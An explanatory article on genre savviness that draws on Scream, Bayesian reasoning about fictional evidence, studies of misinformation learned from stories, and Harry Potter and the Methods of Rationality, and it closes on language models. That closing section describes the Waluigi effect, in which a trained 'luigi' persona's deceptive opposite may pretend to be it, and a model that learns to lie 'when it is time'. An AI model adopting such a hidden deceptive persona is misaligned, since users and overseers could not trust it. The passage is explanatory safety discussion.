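# Genre savviness: reasoning from the conventions of stories

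## What is genre savviness, and why are stories poor evidence about the world?

Genre savviness is the habit of predicting events from the conventions of the kind of story one's situation resembles. Critics and fans mostly use the term for fictional characters. A genre-savvy girl in a horror film, for example, knows from other horror films not to go down to the cellar alone. She is relying on tropes, which are plot turns, character types or settings that recur often enough for an audience to recognise them. Real people also reason this way about their own lives and the future. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, known mainly for work on the dangers of advanced AI, has argued since 2003 that they shouldn't, and he later made the habit a theme of his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Since 2023, researchers have asked whether language models, which learn from huge amounts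 of fiction, also fall into story patterns.

### Characters who know the genre

The wiki TV Tropes, whose volunteer editors catalogue such patterns, has a long entry on the opposite failing, genre blindness. A genre-blind character acts as if they have never seen the kind of story they are in, and learns nothing from living through it. The entry's examples include the James Bond villains who put Bond in an elaborate death trap, from which he always escapes, when they could shoot him. A character can also show wrong genre savviness, which means reasoning from conventions but mistaking the type of story they are in.

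In Wes Craven's *Scream* (1996), teenagers who have watched too many slasher films find themselves in one. One of them, Randy, lectures his friends on how to survive. No Film School's *You Can Learn About Horror Genres from 'Scream'* (2020) lists his rules: no sex, no drink or drugs, no saying "I'll be right back", and everyone is a suspect. This is a pure example of genre savviness. Someone in the same town who had watched many romantic comedies, and so assumed the anonymous phone calls came from a shy admirer, would be wrong genre savvy and would probably be killed early on.

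A character can know a genre's rules and still not follow them, though. In his review of *Scream*, Roger Ebert points to a television reporter who is sharp about everything else but suggests a walk down a deserted country road at night while a slasher is loose.

The killer in this film is a horror fan too. Curry Machado (2023), in *Scream and the Metatextuality of Horror Comedy*, points out that the murderers in the series want to recreate the thrills they saw on screen, while at least one potential victim uses the same knowledge to stay alive. Randy's rules apply in this town in a way they would not in a real one, because somebody is staging murders based on the films Randy learned them from.

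Even so, one of them fails when Sidney, the heroine, has sex and survives. In Review Online (2015) describes this as removing a safety net, because her virginity had led both the audience and the characters to expect her to survive. Craven and the screenwriter Kevin Williamson knew that people expected this and made use of it.

### The condition on which it works

Reasoning from genre is ordinary induction, which works only when the process producing events now is the same one that produced the patterns one knows. This is roughly true for a character in a novel, because an author writes the events for readers who know the genre, as earlier authors did. If the butler was guilty in forty country-house mysteries, a guest in the forty-first has reason to watch the butler.

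The prediction holds only "more or less" because an author can see it coming, as happened with the virginity rule. A character may also not know her own place in the plot. In *Nine Days Down*, a piece of fan fiction summarised on TV Tropes, the heroine is stuck in a prison that acts out horror stories with its captives. She tries to think like a horror reader but gets stuck almost at once, because the conventions favour protagonists over supporting characters and she can't tell which she is. She concludes that no character can outsmart the story, since only the author controls it. That seems too strong, because a character who can't overrule the author can still guess better than chance what the author will do.

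The condition fails in the real world because nobody arranges real events to suit an audience. The TV Tropes entry on genre blindness gives the example of a cough, which in a film means that the character is dying but in life usually means nothing. A real person who ignores a cough is therefore genre-blind, but right to ignore it.

We can see how large the mistake is by using Bayes's rule, which gives how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Its simplest form multiplies the odds on a hypothesis before seeing the evidence (the prior odds) by the likelihood ratio to get the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

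Take a death that looks like suicide, and suppose that the only alternative is murder. The investigator finds a clue, say a missing house key. All the numbers here are invented. The key is missing in 30% of murders and in 10% of suicides, so the clue is three times likelier under murder. In detective novels, 90% of apparent suicides turn out to be murders. In life, 2% do. Out of a thousand such deaths in each world:

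| | Detective novels | Life |
|---|---|---|
| Murders | 900 | 20 |
| Murders with the key missing | 270 | 6 |
| Suicides | 100 | 980 |
| Suicides with the key missing | 10 | 98 |
| Chance of murder, given the missing key | 270 in 280, about 96% | 6 in 104, about 6% |

The clue and the arithmetic are the same in both cases. Only the prior differs, and a reader of detective novels has learned the prior that holds in detective novels. An investigator who starts from a prior of 2% would need evidence 441 times as likely under murder as under suicide just to reach 90%, the novel's prior. TV Tropes includes a line of dialogue in which a colleague reminds a genre-savvy detective that "there are occasionally apparent suicides that are actually suicides."

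If anything, the example favors the detective, because it treats the clue as equally strong evidence in a novel and in real life. A novelist mentions the missing key because it matters to the plot, whereas keys in real houses often go missing for reasons unrelated to any crime.

### Yudkowsky's case against fictional evidence

Yudkowsky named the general mistake in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site for which he wrote many of his essays. He gave the full argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He was annoyed that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They would reply that they weren't claiming the films were true, but only wanted a starting point and saw no reason to waste the thinking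 science fiction writers had already done about the future.

Yudkowsky's first answer in the essay is that storytelling and forecasting have different requirements. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in 2002 when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without a successor. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than a human victory over an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. The stories that reach an audience are selected for being watchable, which has little to do with how probable they are.

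Yudkowsky thinks it isn't enough to correct for this bias by treating heroic victories as less likely than stories suggest and dull catastrophes as more likely, because a story cannot express uncertainty. He illustrates this with a parody in which a hero creeps through an alien spacecraft holding a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. Nobody can write a novel like that. A character may be ignorant, but the author has to decide what the character is holding and every other detail, down to the colour of the earrings.

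Each detail a writer adds to a plot makes it less likely to match reality. If a plot depends on ten independent details and each is 80% likely (these figures are invented), the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. But the audience gets all ten together under a short title like *The Matrix*, so they feel like a single possibility.

The essay's most interesting argument is about where hypotheses come from. Nearly all the evidence an improbable hypothesis needs goes into singling it out from the alternatives, and very little into the final check. A bit of evidence doubles the odds, so the missing key, with its ratio of three, was worth about 1.6 bits. Yudkowsky treats the scenario of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep humans in capsules, as a 100-bit proposition, which makes it one candidate among 2^100, a number with 31 digits. It takes about 98 bits to make such a candidate worth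 considering, at odds of about one to four. Seven more bits bring the odds to 32 to one in favour.

Someone who opens the discussion with "Will AIs put us into capsules?" is checking one possibility without first gathering the 98 bits of evidence needed to single it out. A screenwriter chose that possibility because it suited a story. The figures are illustrative, since nobody can count the possible futures, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Yudkowsky compares starting from a film to letting one's opponent set the terms of a debate. In practice, once someone brings up *The Matrix*, people argue about who would win the war between humans and robots instead of asking how many different kinds of mind one could build, or whether there would be a war at all.

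Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular contributor to LessWrong, accepted most of this but replied to one part. Dai (2010), in *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight*, holds that fiction can't supply much evidence but can supply insight, and credits one 1992 work of fiction with several ideas that greatly influenced Dai's life. Evidence changes how likely we consider the hypotheses we already have, while the main kind of insight is thinking of a new one that deserved a reasonable prior all along. People benefit from such insights because their time and mental capacity are limited, whereas an ideal reasoner would already have worked out every consequence of what it knows.

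For example, a commenter on Dai's post got an early notion of an efficient, goal-seeking agent from the T-1000, the killer robot of *Terminator 2*, one of the films that Yudkowsky complains about. The commenter kept that concept but considers the plot hopeless as a forecast, because a real T-1000 would have killed its target as soon as it had a clear line of sight, and the machines could have sent a nuclear bomb instead.

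Dai's distinction fits Bayes's rule. A story can supply the hypothesis that the dead man's brother did it, but the prior probability has to come from somewhere else. Yudkowsky's argument allows taking the idea from a story, as long as the probability doesn't come from there too. People still disagree about whether getting ideas this way is worthwhile. Another commenter objected that in a sane world people would get their ideas about the future from serious analysis, by asking what could happen rather than what would make an entertaining story. Attention is also limited. Yudkowsky's last complaint is that other people's imaginations stop readers from using their own, so a film that adds one hypothesis may keep people from considering five others. Dai asks whether there is a skill of telling insights from distractions, and leaves the question open. One reader of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* reported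 under the post that the book had felt like an amazingly useful new perspective, but in retrospect had mostly made them paranoid.

### How a film turns into a precedent

The remaining argument in Yudkowsky's essay is that people can treat a film like a historical case even when they don't believe it. No viewers of *The Terminator* hid in a fallout shelter on August 29, 1997, the date of its nuclear war. Yet when someone proposes building a very smart AI, they reply that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, in exactly the tone they would use if it had led to nuclear war on Alpha Centauri. Psychologists call the underlying tendency the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example.

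Yudkowsky once caught himself treating a novel as evidence. In an argument about whether brain-computer interfaces would make people much more intelligent, someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vernor Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* who has very advanced technology but doesn't seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky answered indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then noticed that he was arguing as if the story had really happened. Because the events are invented, they can't show what such technology would do. Vinge's choice to write the character as crippled is only weak evidence, since his reasons may or may not include an honest forecast.

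People can also argue from a story without realising it. *Orwell and fictional evidence for dictatorship stability* (Stuart Armstrong, 2013) discusses an argument that Armstrong had often heard and had made himself: democracies can become dictatorships, but dictatorships become democracies again only through revolution, so a dictatorship with enough surveillance to make revolution impossible would last forever. He suspects that this argument comes from *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and similar novels, and he thinks history doesn't support it. Robespierre fell to members of his own government, and the Terror lasted less than a year. The worst of Stalinism ended with Stalin. Gorbachev opened up the Soviet system by choice, and most of the Latin American dictatorships have given way to democracies. Armstrong adds that better surveillance, or a world government whose citizens had no neighbouring countries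 to envy, might change this, but he asks people to argue for that from evidence.

One of his readers pointed out that Stalin and Mao were extreme cases, so their successors would probably have been milder by chance alone. Stalin's own regime also got much worse ten or twenty years after the revolution. Another reader objected that specialists in international relations already assume dictatorships are unstable, and that Orwell had shown in some detail how his particular regime would last, so his account should be answered on its merits.

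The causal claim is the weakest part of Armstrong's argument. He keeps hearing the belief in conversation, and it appears in a famous novel, but he has no evidence that people got it from the novel. They could have picked it up from the example of North Korea.

### What readers pick up from stories

Psychologists have tested a simpler version of the charge, that people who read a false statement in a story later repeat it as fact. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, gave people short stories containing true and false statements about the real world, then a general knowledge test after a short delay. Readers used information from the stories in their answers, including the errors. They knew they were drawing on the stories, but they also became more likely to believe that they had known the "facts" before the experiment, even when these were errors that people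 who hadn't read the stories rarely made. This finding is quite close to what Armstrong suspects about Orwell.

*Credible narrators and misinformed readers* (Houghton, Poirier and Klin, 2022) gives a sense of the size of the effect. In the study, 72 undergraduates read two stories with 24 facts in them. Each fact had a true, a false and a neutral version, and different students got different versions. For example, a character wanted to cross "the Pacific, the world's largest ocean", the Atlantic under the same description, or just the world's largest ocean, with no name. After five minutes of putting digits or letters in order, the students took a test, with instructions to leave a question blank rather than guess. They gave the false answer 36.5% of the time after reading the false version, compared with 4.6% after the neutral version. They gave the correct answer 21.2% of the time after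 the false version, compared with 30.6% after the neutral one.

The experiment also varied how reliable the narrator seemed. Readers repeated 32.3% of her errors when she came across as forgetful and irresponsible, compared with 40.6% when she seemed reliable. Even the lower rate was many times the neutral rate.

Already knowing the correct facts does little to stop readers from picking up errors from stories. Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, questioned people two weeks before they read the stories. After reading, people repeated errors on questions they had earlier answered correctly, even those they had been surest of. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, found that warning readers didn't help either. Fazio and Marsh (2008), in *Slowing presentation speed increases illusions of knowledge*, slowed the text down to give readers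 time to notice the mistakes, but the readers repeated more of them.

*Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* (Rapp, Hinze and colleagues, 2013) tested general claims, such as that mental illness is contagious or that seat belts don't save lives. These are somewhat closer than the name of an ocean to a theory of how machines or dictators behave. In the study, 28 students read a 19-page kidnapping story whose characters brought up true or false versions of the claims in conversation. The students then judged whether statements were true "in everyday life". They got 29% wrong where the story had given them the false claim, against 15% where it had given them the true one. Another 28 students, who read an unrelated detective story, also got about 15% wrong, so the false claims increased errors but the true ones didn't reduce them.

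The one thing that helped was making people correct the text as they read. When readers had a pencil and instructions to fix errors, the gap between false and true claims shrank from about 15 percentage points to about 4. Students later gave wrong answers on 11% of the items where they had corrected a false claim, and on 26% of the items where they had missed it. Some of that difference must arise because people correct what they already know well. Still, in both studies by Fazio and Marsh, readers who had to flag errors as they read repeated fewer of them.

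None of these experiments measured whether readers absorb a story's priors, such as how often an apparent suicide is a murder. The closest evidence is a finding by Shanahan and Morgan (1999), cited by Houghton and colleagues, that watching violence on television can make people more afraid of becoming victims. Houghton and colleagues also describe a 2014 experiment by Rapp's group in which readers relied less on false statements when the story had a fantasy or science fiction setting, presumably because they could more easily remember where the statements came from. If the same holds for larger ideas, a realistic novel about a police state or a detective series set in an ordinary town may mislead readers more than a story about killer robots from the future.

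## What does Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality say about reasoning from stories?

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is a fan fiction novel by Yudkowsky, published online in chapters from 2010 to 2015 and set in an altered version of J. K. Rowling's world. The main change, as TV Tropes summarises it, is that Harry's aunt Petunia married a scientist, so Harry believes in experiments when he arrives at Hogwarts, the school for wizards. He has also read many fantasy novels and keeps noticing that his life resembles them. As in Rowling's first book, his enemy Lord Voldemort is already at the school, hidden in the body of Professor Quirrell, who teaches defence against dark magic.

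Yudkowsky's opening note calls HPMOR a rationalist story, with mysteries that readers can and should solve. Characters in rationalist fiction succeed by reasoning that the reader could follow and copy. Predicting events from genre is an awkward case. It should work for Harry, because an author decides what happens to him, but not for readers in real life.

### What Harry learned from fantasy novels

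Harry's best genre reasoning comes on his first evening at school (chapter 12). As he takes off the enchanted hat that sorts new pupils into houses, he hears a whisper left by the long-dead wizard Salazar Slytherin, inviting him to seek out Slytherin's secrets. Harry starts planning how to investigate, then realizes that this is the sort of moment people look back on years later as the point where everything started going wrong. So in chapter 14 he reports the whisper to Professor McGonagall, the deputy headmistress, and suggests that experts remove the spell. She tells him that a student died fifty years ago, the last time anyone heard that message.

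Harry avoids one of the best-known conventions of children's fantasy by deciding to tell a responsible adult about a strange magical message. In *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore*, a 2025 interview with Yudkowsky, Gretta calls it a major flaw in many books about young wizards that the children don't ask a grown-up for help. Stories alerted Harry to the danger, but telling an adult would be sensible even if no such stories existed.

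Harry turns down a large number of house points because he thinks they would be unfair to his classmates. McGonagall then rewards him with the loan of a magical necklace, which she lends only to pupils who have shown that they are responsible. Harry concludes that refusing money until someone offers you a magic item works in real life and not only in computer games. His rule fits what happened, but he was given the necklace because he had behaved well.

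The necklace is a Time-Turner, which sends its wearer up to six hours back in time. It also explains the puzzle of chapter 13, in which Harry oversleeps and finds notes awarding and deducting points in a game with unknown rules. One note is in his handwriting and includes a password he invented years earlier and never told anyone. He asks a portrait about the game. She answers that if it is a riddle, the answer is life, and that if it is real, she doesn't know. With one guess left, Harry says that the game represents life, and he loses.

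He treats his main suspect the same way. When Harry steps in to stop some older boys bullying a pupil, a note threatens to report any further interference to the "Game Authorities". Soon afterwards, Professor Sprout appears and stops the fight. Harry wonders whether whoever runs the game sent her, which is a reasonable inference from the note and turns out to be correct. He then also considers whether Sprout runs the game herself, because he has read a few mystery novels and she is the last person anyone would suspect. In fact, Harry runs it himself. Later that morning he travels back five hours, plants the notes and asks Sprout to be there.

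The fantasy novels also mislead him about his temper. After the fight he recalls that the hero of such stories tries to suppress his anger, fails, goes on a long journey of self-discovery and learns to accept it. Harry decides to save time by skipping the journey. In chapter 15 he assumes that his "mysterious dark side" must give him magical power, so when he can't chill a glass of water by magic, he makes himself furious and tries again, with no effect. His classmate Hermione, who has already frozen hers, helps him with the spell, and the water gets a little cooler. Yudkowsky told Gretta that he doesn't think of the dark side as supernatural. It consists of mental habits that Voldemort left in Harry's brain when Harry was a baby.

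One of Harry's predictions does come true. In *Chapter 107* Quirrell, whom Harry now knows to be Voldemort, takes out a false tooth that turns into a wand. Harry recognises it as the yew wand with a phoenix-feather core that a wandmaker once described to him. He had memorised the details because they seemed "Plot-Relevant". He was right, but this doesn't help him, because Voldemort is already using the wand and also has a gun. Knowing that a described object will matter later isn't enough to work out how it will matter or what to do about it.

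### Playing a part

Quirrell uses what others expect of a villain. In his first speech to the school (chapter 12), he declines to threaten the pupils because a dreadful threat would be clichéd, and says he prides himself on having more imagination than that. In *Chapter 107*, he explains how he gains from other people's expectations. He and Harry are passing through the chambers that guard the Philosopher's Stone when they reach one built by Severus Snape, the potions teacher. To get through, a visitor must brew a potion from an absurdly long recipe that calls for bellflowers thirty-five separate times.

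Quirrell tells Harry that Snape "does not know me, he only knows Lord Voldemort". Snape has seen Voldemort shriek with frustration and act on impulse, and may expect him to be too proud to follow a schoolroom recipe. Quirrell says he would follow it with a smile and take his revenge later. His point is that people who plan against the role someone plays may be wrong about how that person will act.

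Even so, Quirrell can't work out what Snape has planned, because he doesn't know how far ahead Snape thinks he will reason. Harry suggests that Snape expects Voldemort to pass the test of patience, and that the room is really meant to delay him for an hour. Quirrell finds this plausible, and if it is right, Snape has already seen through the part Quirrell plays.

Quirrell's advice is sound, but he doesn't follow it with Harry. When a reader asked in 2025 how Voldemort, who is Quirrell, had planned to stop Harry confiding in the staff, Yudkowsky answered that Voldemort had expected Harry to be a younger copy of himself. It never occurred to him that Harry might tell McGonagall about Slytherin's whisper. He had cast Harry in a part, as Snape may have done with him.

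Harry tries to use Quirrell's role as his teacher against him. In chapter 107, he talks to Quirrell, now his captor, as he did when Quirrell was his teacher, hoping to remind him of how things were between them. After the final fight, in chapter 115, Harry decides that Professor Quirrell was only another of Voldemort's masks. Yet he notices that Voldemort never had him tortured, and wonders whether some fellow feeling was real.

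Dumbledore, the headmaster, seems to believe in stories more firmly than any other character, and he constantly talks as if Harry were the hero of one. Yudkowsky told Gretta that this is a pretence. Dumbledore knows from reading the prophecies, rather than from genre conventions, that large events really will depend on Harry, and it quietly amuses him that nobody takes him seriously.

Dumbledore knows roughly how the plot will go, but he still mistakes his own place in it. One prophecy suggests that Harry may have to raise his hand against his mentor. Dumbledore thinks he is that mentor, and in a letter he leaves for Harry, he writes that he had feared becoming the darkness Harry must overcome. The prophecy refers to Quirrell, who is also Harry's mentor, and Dumbledore was on the right side all along.

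Some minor characters behave as the genre predicts because they have picked up its conventions themselves. Crabbe and Goyle, the two thugs who follow Harry's schoolmate Draco Malfoy around, act like stage henchmen. Yudkowsky explained to Gretta that they had seen such pairs in plays as children and thought that was who they were supposed to be. Anyone who knows those plays could therefore predict Crabbe and Goyle's behavior fairly well without believing in an author. By contrast, nobody has told Draco that he is the villain, and Yudkowsky thinks that is why he doesn't become one.

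Harry has an author and readers don't. Yudkowsky's most useful answer to this problem is that he often gives a convention a cause inside the story. Crabbe and Goyle, for example, act out a convention without meaning to, as the killers in *Scream* do on purpose. When life looks like a story, a reader can copy this reasoning by asking who or what would be making it go that way.

### The final exam

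In chapter 113 Yudkowsky removes several conventions at once. Harry stands naked in a graveyard with only his wand, facing Voldemort and 36 of his followers, the Death Eaters. They will fire if he raises the wand or speaks anything but Parseltongue, the language of snakes, in which nobody can lie. The chapter ends with a "final exam" that gives readers 60 hours to find a way for Harry to escape immediate death. They will get a full ending if they succeed and a shorter, sadder one if they fail.

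Yudkowsky rules out a rescue by telling readers that "the cavalry is not coming". Everyone who might want to help Harry thinks he is at a Quidditch match. Harry may use only abilities shown in earlier chapters, so he can't discover a new power under pressure. He can't talk Voldemort into reforming, and his future self won't arrive by Time-Turner to save him. Fantasy heroes often escape in these ways, so a reader who knows the genre would probably try them first.

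Yudkowsky also rules out vaguer answers, such as that Harry talks his way out because he is very clever. He cites Vinge's Principle, the idea that if you know exactly what a smart mind would do, you must be at least that smart yourself. Harry may therefore think of anything a reader can explain how to do, and nothing else. A reader who reasons that heroes always survive may well be right about how the story ends, but still has no solution to submit.

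Harry's solution, in chapter 114, relies on his ability to transform part of an object without speaking, which Voldemort does not know is possible. While stalling in Parseltongue, he turns a tiny amount of material at the tip of his wand into thread, loops it round the Death Eaters' necks and Voldemort's wrists, changes it into carbon nanotubes and pulls it tight. He then stuns Voldemort with a spell that swerves to follow its target.

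Harry doesn't need to know that he is in a story to do any of this, but Yudkowsky had to put the pieces there for him. The first lines of chapter 1 describe a sliver of silver in the moonlight and falling black robes, which turn out to be the thread and the dying Death Eaters. In a 2020 podcast, Yudkowsky called the exam perhaps the novel's largest literary flaw because it is a clever puzzle that lacks the depth of the rest, and said he couldn't change it after so much foreshadowing. The exam is also unrealistic because readers knew that someone had set it and expected it to have an answer, whereas a person in serious danger can't be sure there is one.

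### Should Harry have seen it coming?

In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, the blogger su3su2u1 gave the novel one and a half stars out of five and criticized how Harry reasons from stories. Harry says things like "the hero of story such-and-such would do this" and claims to understand mysterious prophecies from books, yet he fails to see that Voldemort has possessed Quirrell or that his own dark side comes from Voldemort. The reviewer considers both obvious to anyone who has read Rowling, and thinks a boy who has read so many similar books should know as much as the reader does. The review also objects that Yudkowsky mocks clichés and then uses them. In the LessWrong discussion *harry potter and the methods of rationality*, an admirer praises the novel for the same thing, saying that Harry jokes about his life being a fantasy cliché, but HPMOR "plays almost every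 trope completely straight".

Part of the objection is unfair to Harry. He has read fantasy, but not the Rowling books from which su3su2u1 learned that Voldemort is hiding behind Quirrell. General knowledge of the genre is much weaker evidence. It might suggest that a trusted adult will turn out to be a traitor, but Hogwarts has many adults, and in chapter 13 the same kind of genre reasoning led Harry to suspect Professor Sprout.

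It was not obvious to everyone who knew Rowling's books that Quirrell, the Defence Professor, was Voldemort. Yudkowsky told Gretta that he had expected readers to work this out much more easily than they did. Some argued in detail that Quirrell was Harry, travelling back in time. Harry feels a sense of doom around Quirrell, and in a nearby chapter he thinks about how time-reversed matter looks like antimatter, which explodes when it meets ordinary matter. These readers took this for deliberate foreshadowing. Yudkowsky said their reading made sense, but he had never intended it and would have removed the false clue if he had noticed it. The readers knew that the story had an author and that its mysteries had solutions, but their genre reasoning still led them to the wrong answer.

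In another reply, a reader in the 2025 LessWrong discussion of the interview compared the final exam unfavourably with the end of the video game *Veil of Darkness*, in which an ordinary man defeats a thousand-year-old vampire. He nails the coffin shut, wears garlic, makes himself temporarily blind so that the vampire can't control his mind, and releases the sunlight that the vampire has stolen. The reader thought people could actually use the game's lesson about preparation.

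Another participant answered that the plan would fail in rationalist fiction because its villains are genre savvy too. They know the hero is supposed to win, so they imagine how that might happen and take precautions. A vampire like that would have guarded his coffin and found a way round garlic. Such an enemy would most likely lose to something he had never thought of, as Voldemort does.

If that is right, genre savviness is worth less when everyone has it, because each side has prepared for the conventions the other relies on. It also helps explain why Harry is slow to suspect Quirrell, who is careful about how he appears. In chapter 19 Quirrell has older pupils overpower Harry until he begs for mercy, then praises him and sends him to a quiet room with a book and some chocolate. Yudkowsky told Gretta that the chocolate was meant to preserve Harry's high opinion of Quirrell. This only partly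 excuses Harry, who had plenty of reason to wonder about a teacher who treated him that way, and about the sense of doom.

Yudkowsky has said that even a modestly intelligent character will try to throw out the author's plot. He first planned for Harry to escape from Azkaban, the wizards' prison, by making a rocket on his own and riding it out, then realised that Harry would have seen this as suicidal and refused. Hermione wouldn't have gone along with his first plans for a conflict between her and Draco either, so he had to write several extra chapters to set it up. He also advises writers to give a strong hero stronger opposition rather than weaken the hero with arbitrary flaws. That is why Hermione beats Harry in every class except broomstick riding, and why Quirrell is an older, wiser and more evil version of him.

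Characters written this way probably make a story more realistic from one step to the next, but the author still chooses the circumstances. Yudkowsky needed Harry not to confide in adults later in the book, and recalls asking himself how he was going to stop these people from being sensible. So he had Harry see Dumbledore set fire to a chicken, and manoeuvred McGonagall into telling Harry that she didn't want to hear anything bad about the Defence Professor. Each reaction is believable, but the sequence happened because the plot needed it. A reader can learn from HPMOR how a sensible child might react to an unreliable headmaster, but not how often headmasters are unreliable.

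### Can a novel show that a method works?

A similar criticism applies to rationalist fiction as a whole. If an author invents both the problem and the result, the hero's success is no evidence that the hero's method works. su3su2u1 accuses Yudkowsky of building a silly world so that Harry can win easily. In chapter 4, for example, Harry learns that the wizards' bank will turn silver into coins for a fee of about 5%. He realises that he could use wizard gold to buy silver outside the magical world, have it made into coins, exchange those for more gold than he started with, and repeat. Rowling never explained the details of this system, so Yudkowsky wrote the loophole that Harry finds. In a real market, traders would probably have closed it long ago.

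su3su2u1 adds a point from another blogger, nostalgebraist: someone who has just discovered that magic exists can no longer trust probabilities learned in a world without it. Harry's quick conclusions should therefore often be wrong, but they keep turning out right.

In chapter 12 of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Harry experiments with Comed-Tea, a drink that seems to make something funny happen so that whoever is drinking it chokes. He opens a can during a speech by Dumbledore, chokes when the headmaster talks nonsense, and concludes that the drink can control reality. Two chapters later he realizes that he had cause and effect backwards, and that the charm gives people an urge to drink just before something funny happens. He already had the evidence, because he had felt the same urge before Dumbledore's next speech, resisted it, and choked on his own saliva.

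Readers can check this argument for themselves. If an effect appears without its supposed cause, something else may have caused it, and this holds whether or not Comed-Tea exists. Like a textbook exercise, the scene can teach a way of reasoning, which is close to what Wei Dai meant by insight, but Harry's success can't show how often that reasoning works outside the book.

The novel's factual claims are more of a problem. Yudkowsky promises in his opening note that all the science is real, but su3su2u1 says that most of the references are wrong. When McGonagall turns into a cat in chapter 2, Harry protests that she has violated conservation of energy, and that giving it up destroys unitarity, the rule in quantum mechanics that probabilities always add up to one. su3su2u1 points out that unitarity can hold without conservation of energy, which follows from the laws of physics being the same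 at all times. Yudkowsky also warns in the note that not everything Harry does is a lesson in wisdom, but this may not help much, because warnings worked poorly in Marsh and Fazio's experiment.

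## Why might a language model behave like a character in a story?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is first trained to predict how a passage of text continues. Developers gather a huge collection of books, web pages, forum threads and computer code, and adjust the model until it predicts this text well. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again.

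To predict a story well, a model needs some understanding of the characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5 at this stage of its training. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and in the model's continuation he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to represent that David wants the job and that Linda doesn't know it.

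Training a language model to predict text favours likely text over true text. A model asked which colour angers a bull may answer "red", because that is what people usually write. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a LessWrong essay by Cleo Nardo (2023), points out that a better model of the internet would repeat such misconceptions more often.

Developers therefore train the model further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the model to give answers that this program scores highly.

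### One model, many possible authors

Nardo's essay builds on the simulator view, which Marks and colleagues credit to several earlier writers, including the pseudonymous janus in 2022. On this view, a language model is a simulator that can continue a text as any of the many authors or characters who might have produced it. Each one it portrays is called a simulacrum. The model can write David as someone who wants things without wanting anything itself, much as the laws of physics govern people without sharing their goals.

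The prompt, meaning the text that the model has to continue, affects which simulacra appear. Nardo treats this as a roughly Bayesian update. Every possible source of text starts with a weight that depends on the training, and the prompt changes it:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability that this source would write the prompt

The model's prediction is then an average of what all these sources would write next, with the heavier ones counting for more.

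This explains why flattery can improve a model's answers. If the prompt describes Alice, a smart and honest assistant with an encyclopaedia to hand, who is then asked a question, the answer is more likely to be right because characters like her tend to give right answers. Nardo's other character, Jane, has an IQ of 9000, perfect honesty and a computer of unlimited power. Nobody describes a real person that way, so the model is more likely to continue the text as bad fiction, in which geniuses make stupid mistakes when the plot requires them.

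An example with invented numbers shows how this could make Jane worse than Alice. Suppose Alice's description leaves 90% of the weight on factual writing and 10% on bad fiction, and that an IQ of 9000 appears a thousand times as often in bad fiction. Adding that IQ to the description changes the odds from 9 to 1 in favour of factual writing to about 111 to 1 against. If clever characters answer correctly 95% of the time in factual writing and 60% of the time in bad fiction, Alice is right 91.5% of the time and Jane only about 60%.

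Nardo takes the description of bad fiction from Yudkowsky, who complained that "intelligent" characters merely speak a dozen languages, beat a grandmaster at chess and talk technobabble. Jane is therefore more likely than Alice to invent a gadget but less likely to give a correct blueprint for one. This is a prediction, since Nardo reports no test comparing the two.

Nardo thinks a prompt can't rule out fiction by opening with a promise that the following story is completely true, and cites the philosopher Jacques Derrida's remark that there is no "outside-text". Readers of a printed novel treat the blurb as a reliable statement about the book, whereas a model receives the promise and the story as one stretch of text. The promise helps only if it appears more often in true accounts than in invented ones. A text that opens by claiming to be "super-duper definitely 100% true" and then introduces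 Jane is probably still fiction.

One commenter suggested that developers put a special token, one that appears nowhere on the internet, before statements they know to be true. The model might then learn to treat the token as a mark of truth. The commenter doubted that this would carry over to harder questions, such as whether a new machine would kill everyone. Another warned that the model could learn a different rule that fits the same examples, such as that the token precedes true statements until it is time to lie. Nardo replied that if training could make a model take such text as literally true, that would solve a big part of the problem of making AI safe.

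### The Waluigi effect

The Waluigi effect is the claim that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it. The name comes from Nintendo's video games, in which Luigi is Mario's brother and Waluigi is Luigi's spiteful rival. Nardo uses "luigi" for the well-behaved character a developer wants and "waluigi" for its opposite, which may pretend to be the luigi.

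In Nardo's example, a prompt has a chatbot named Bob agree that croissants are terrible and that a patriot eats bacon and eggs. Someone who read this exchange on the first page of a novel might guess that the book was about a tyranny that controls breakfast and that Bob secretly loved croissants. Rebels would approach him at the end of chapter one, and by the end of the book he would start the uprising that defeats the tyranny. But Bob could also be a character in a romantic comedy who really does hate croissants. A model that has learned from novels would assign some probability to each story.

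Nardo gives three explanations for the effect. One is that rules tend to appear where people break them. A forum that bans discussion of pink elephants has probably had trouble with people discussing them, and a country with a law against motorbike gangs probably has motorbike gangs. This pattern doesn't depend on fiction, so taking novels out of the training data wouldn't remove it.

Another explanation is that once a character has been specified, specifying its opposite takes little more information. Nardo pictures a chatbot's character as a list of traits with a number beside each, such as +0.8 for polite and −0.7 for racist. The traits are complicated, but changing a plus to a minus takes very little information. The waluigi therefore has a low Kolmogorov complexity given the luigi, meaning that a very short program could turn a description of one into a description of the other. As Yudkowsky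 argued about *The Matrix*, nearly all the work goes into singling out one candidate, and here the developer has already done that work by specifying the luigi.

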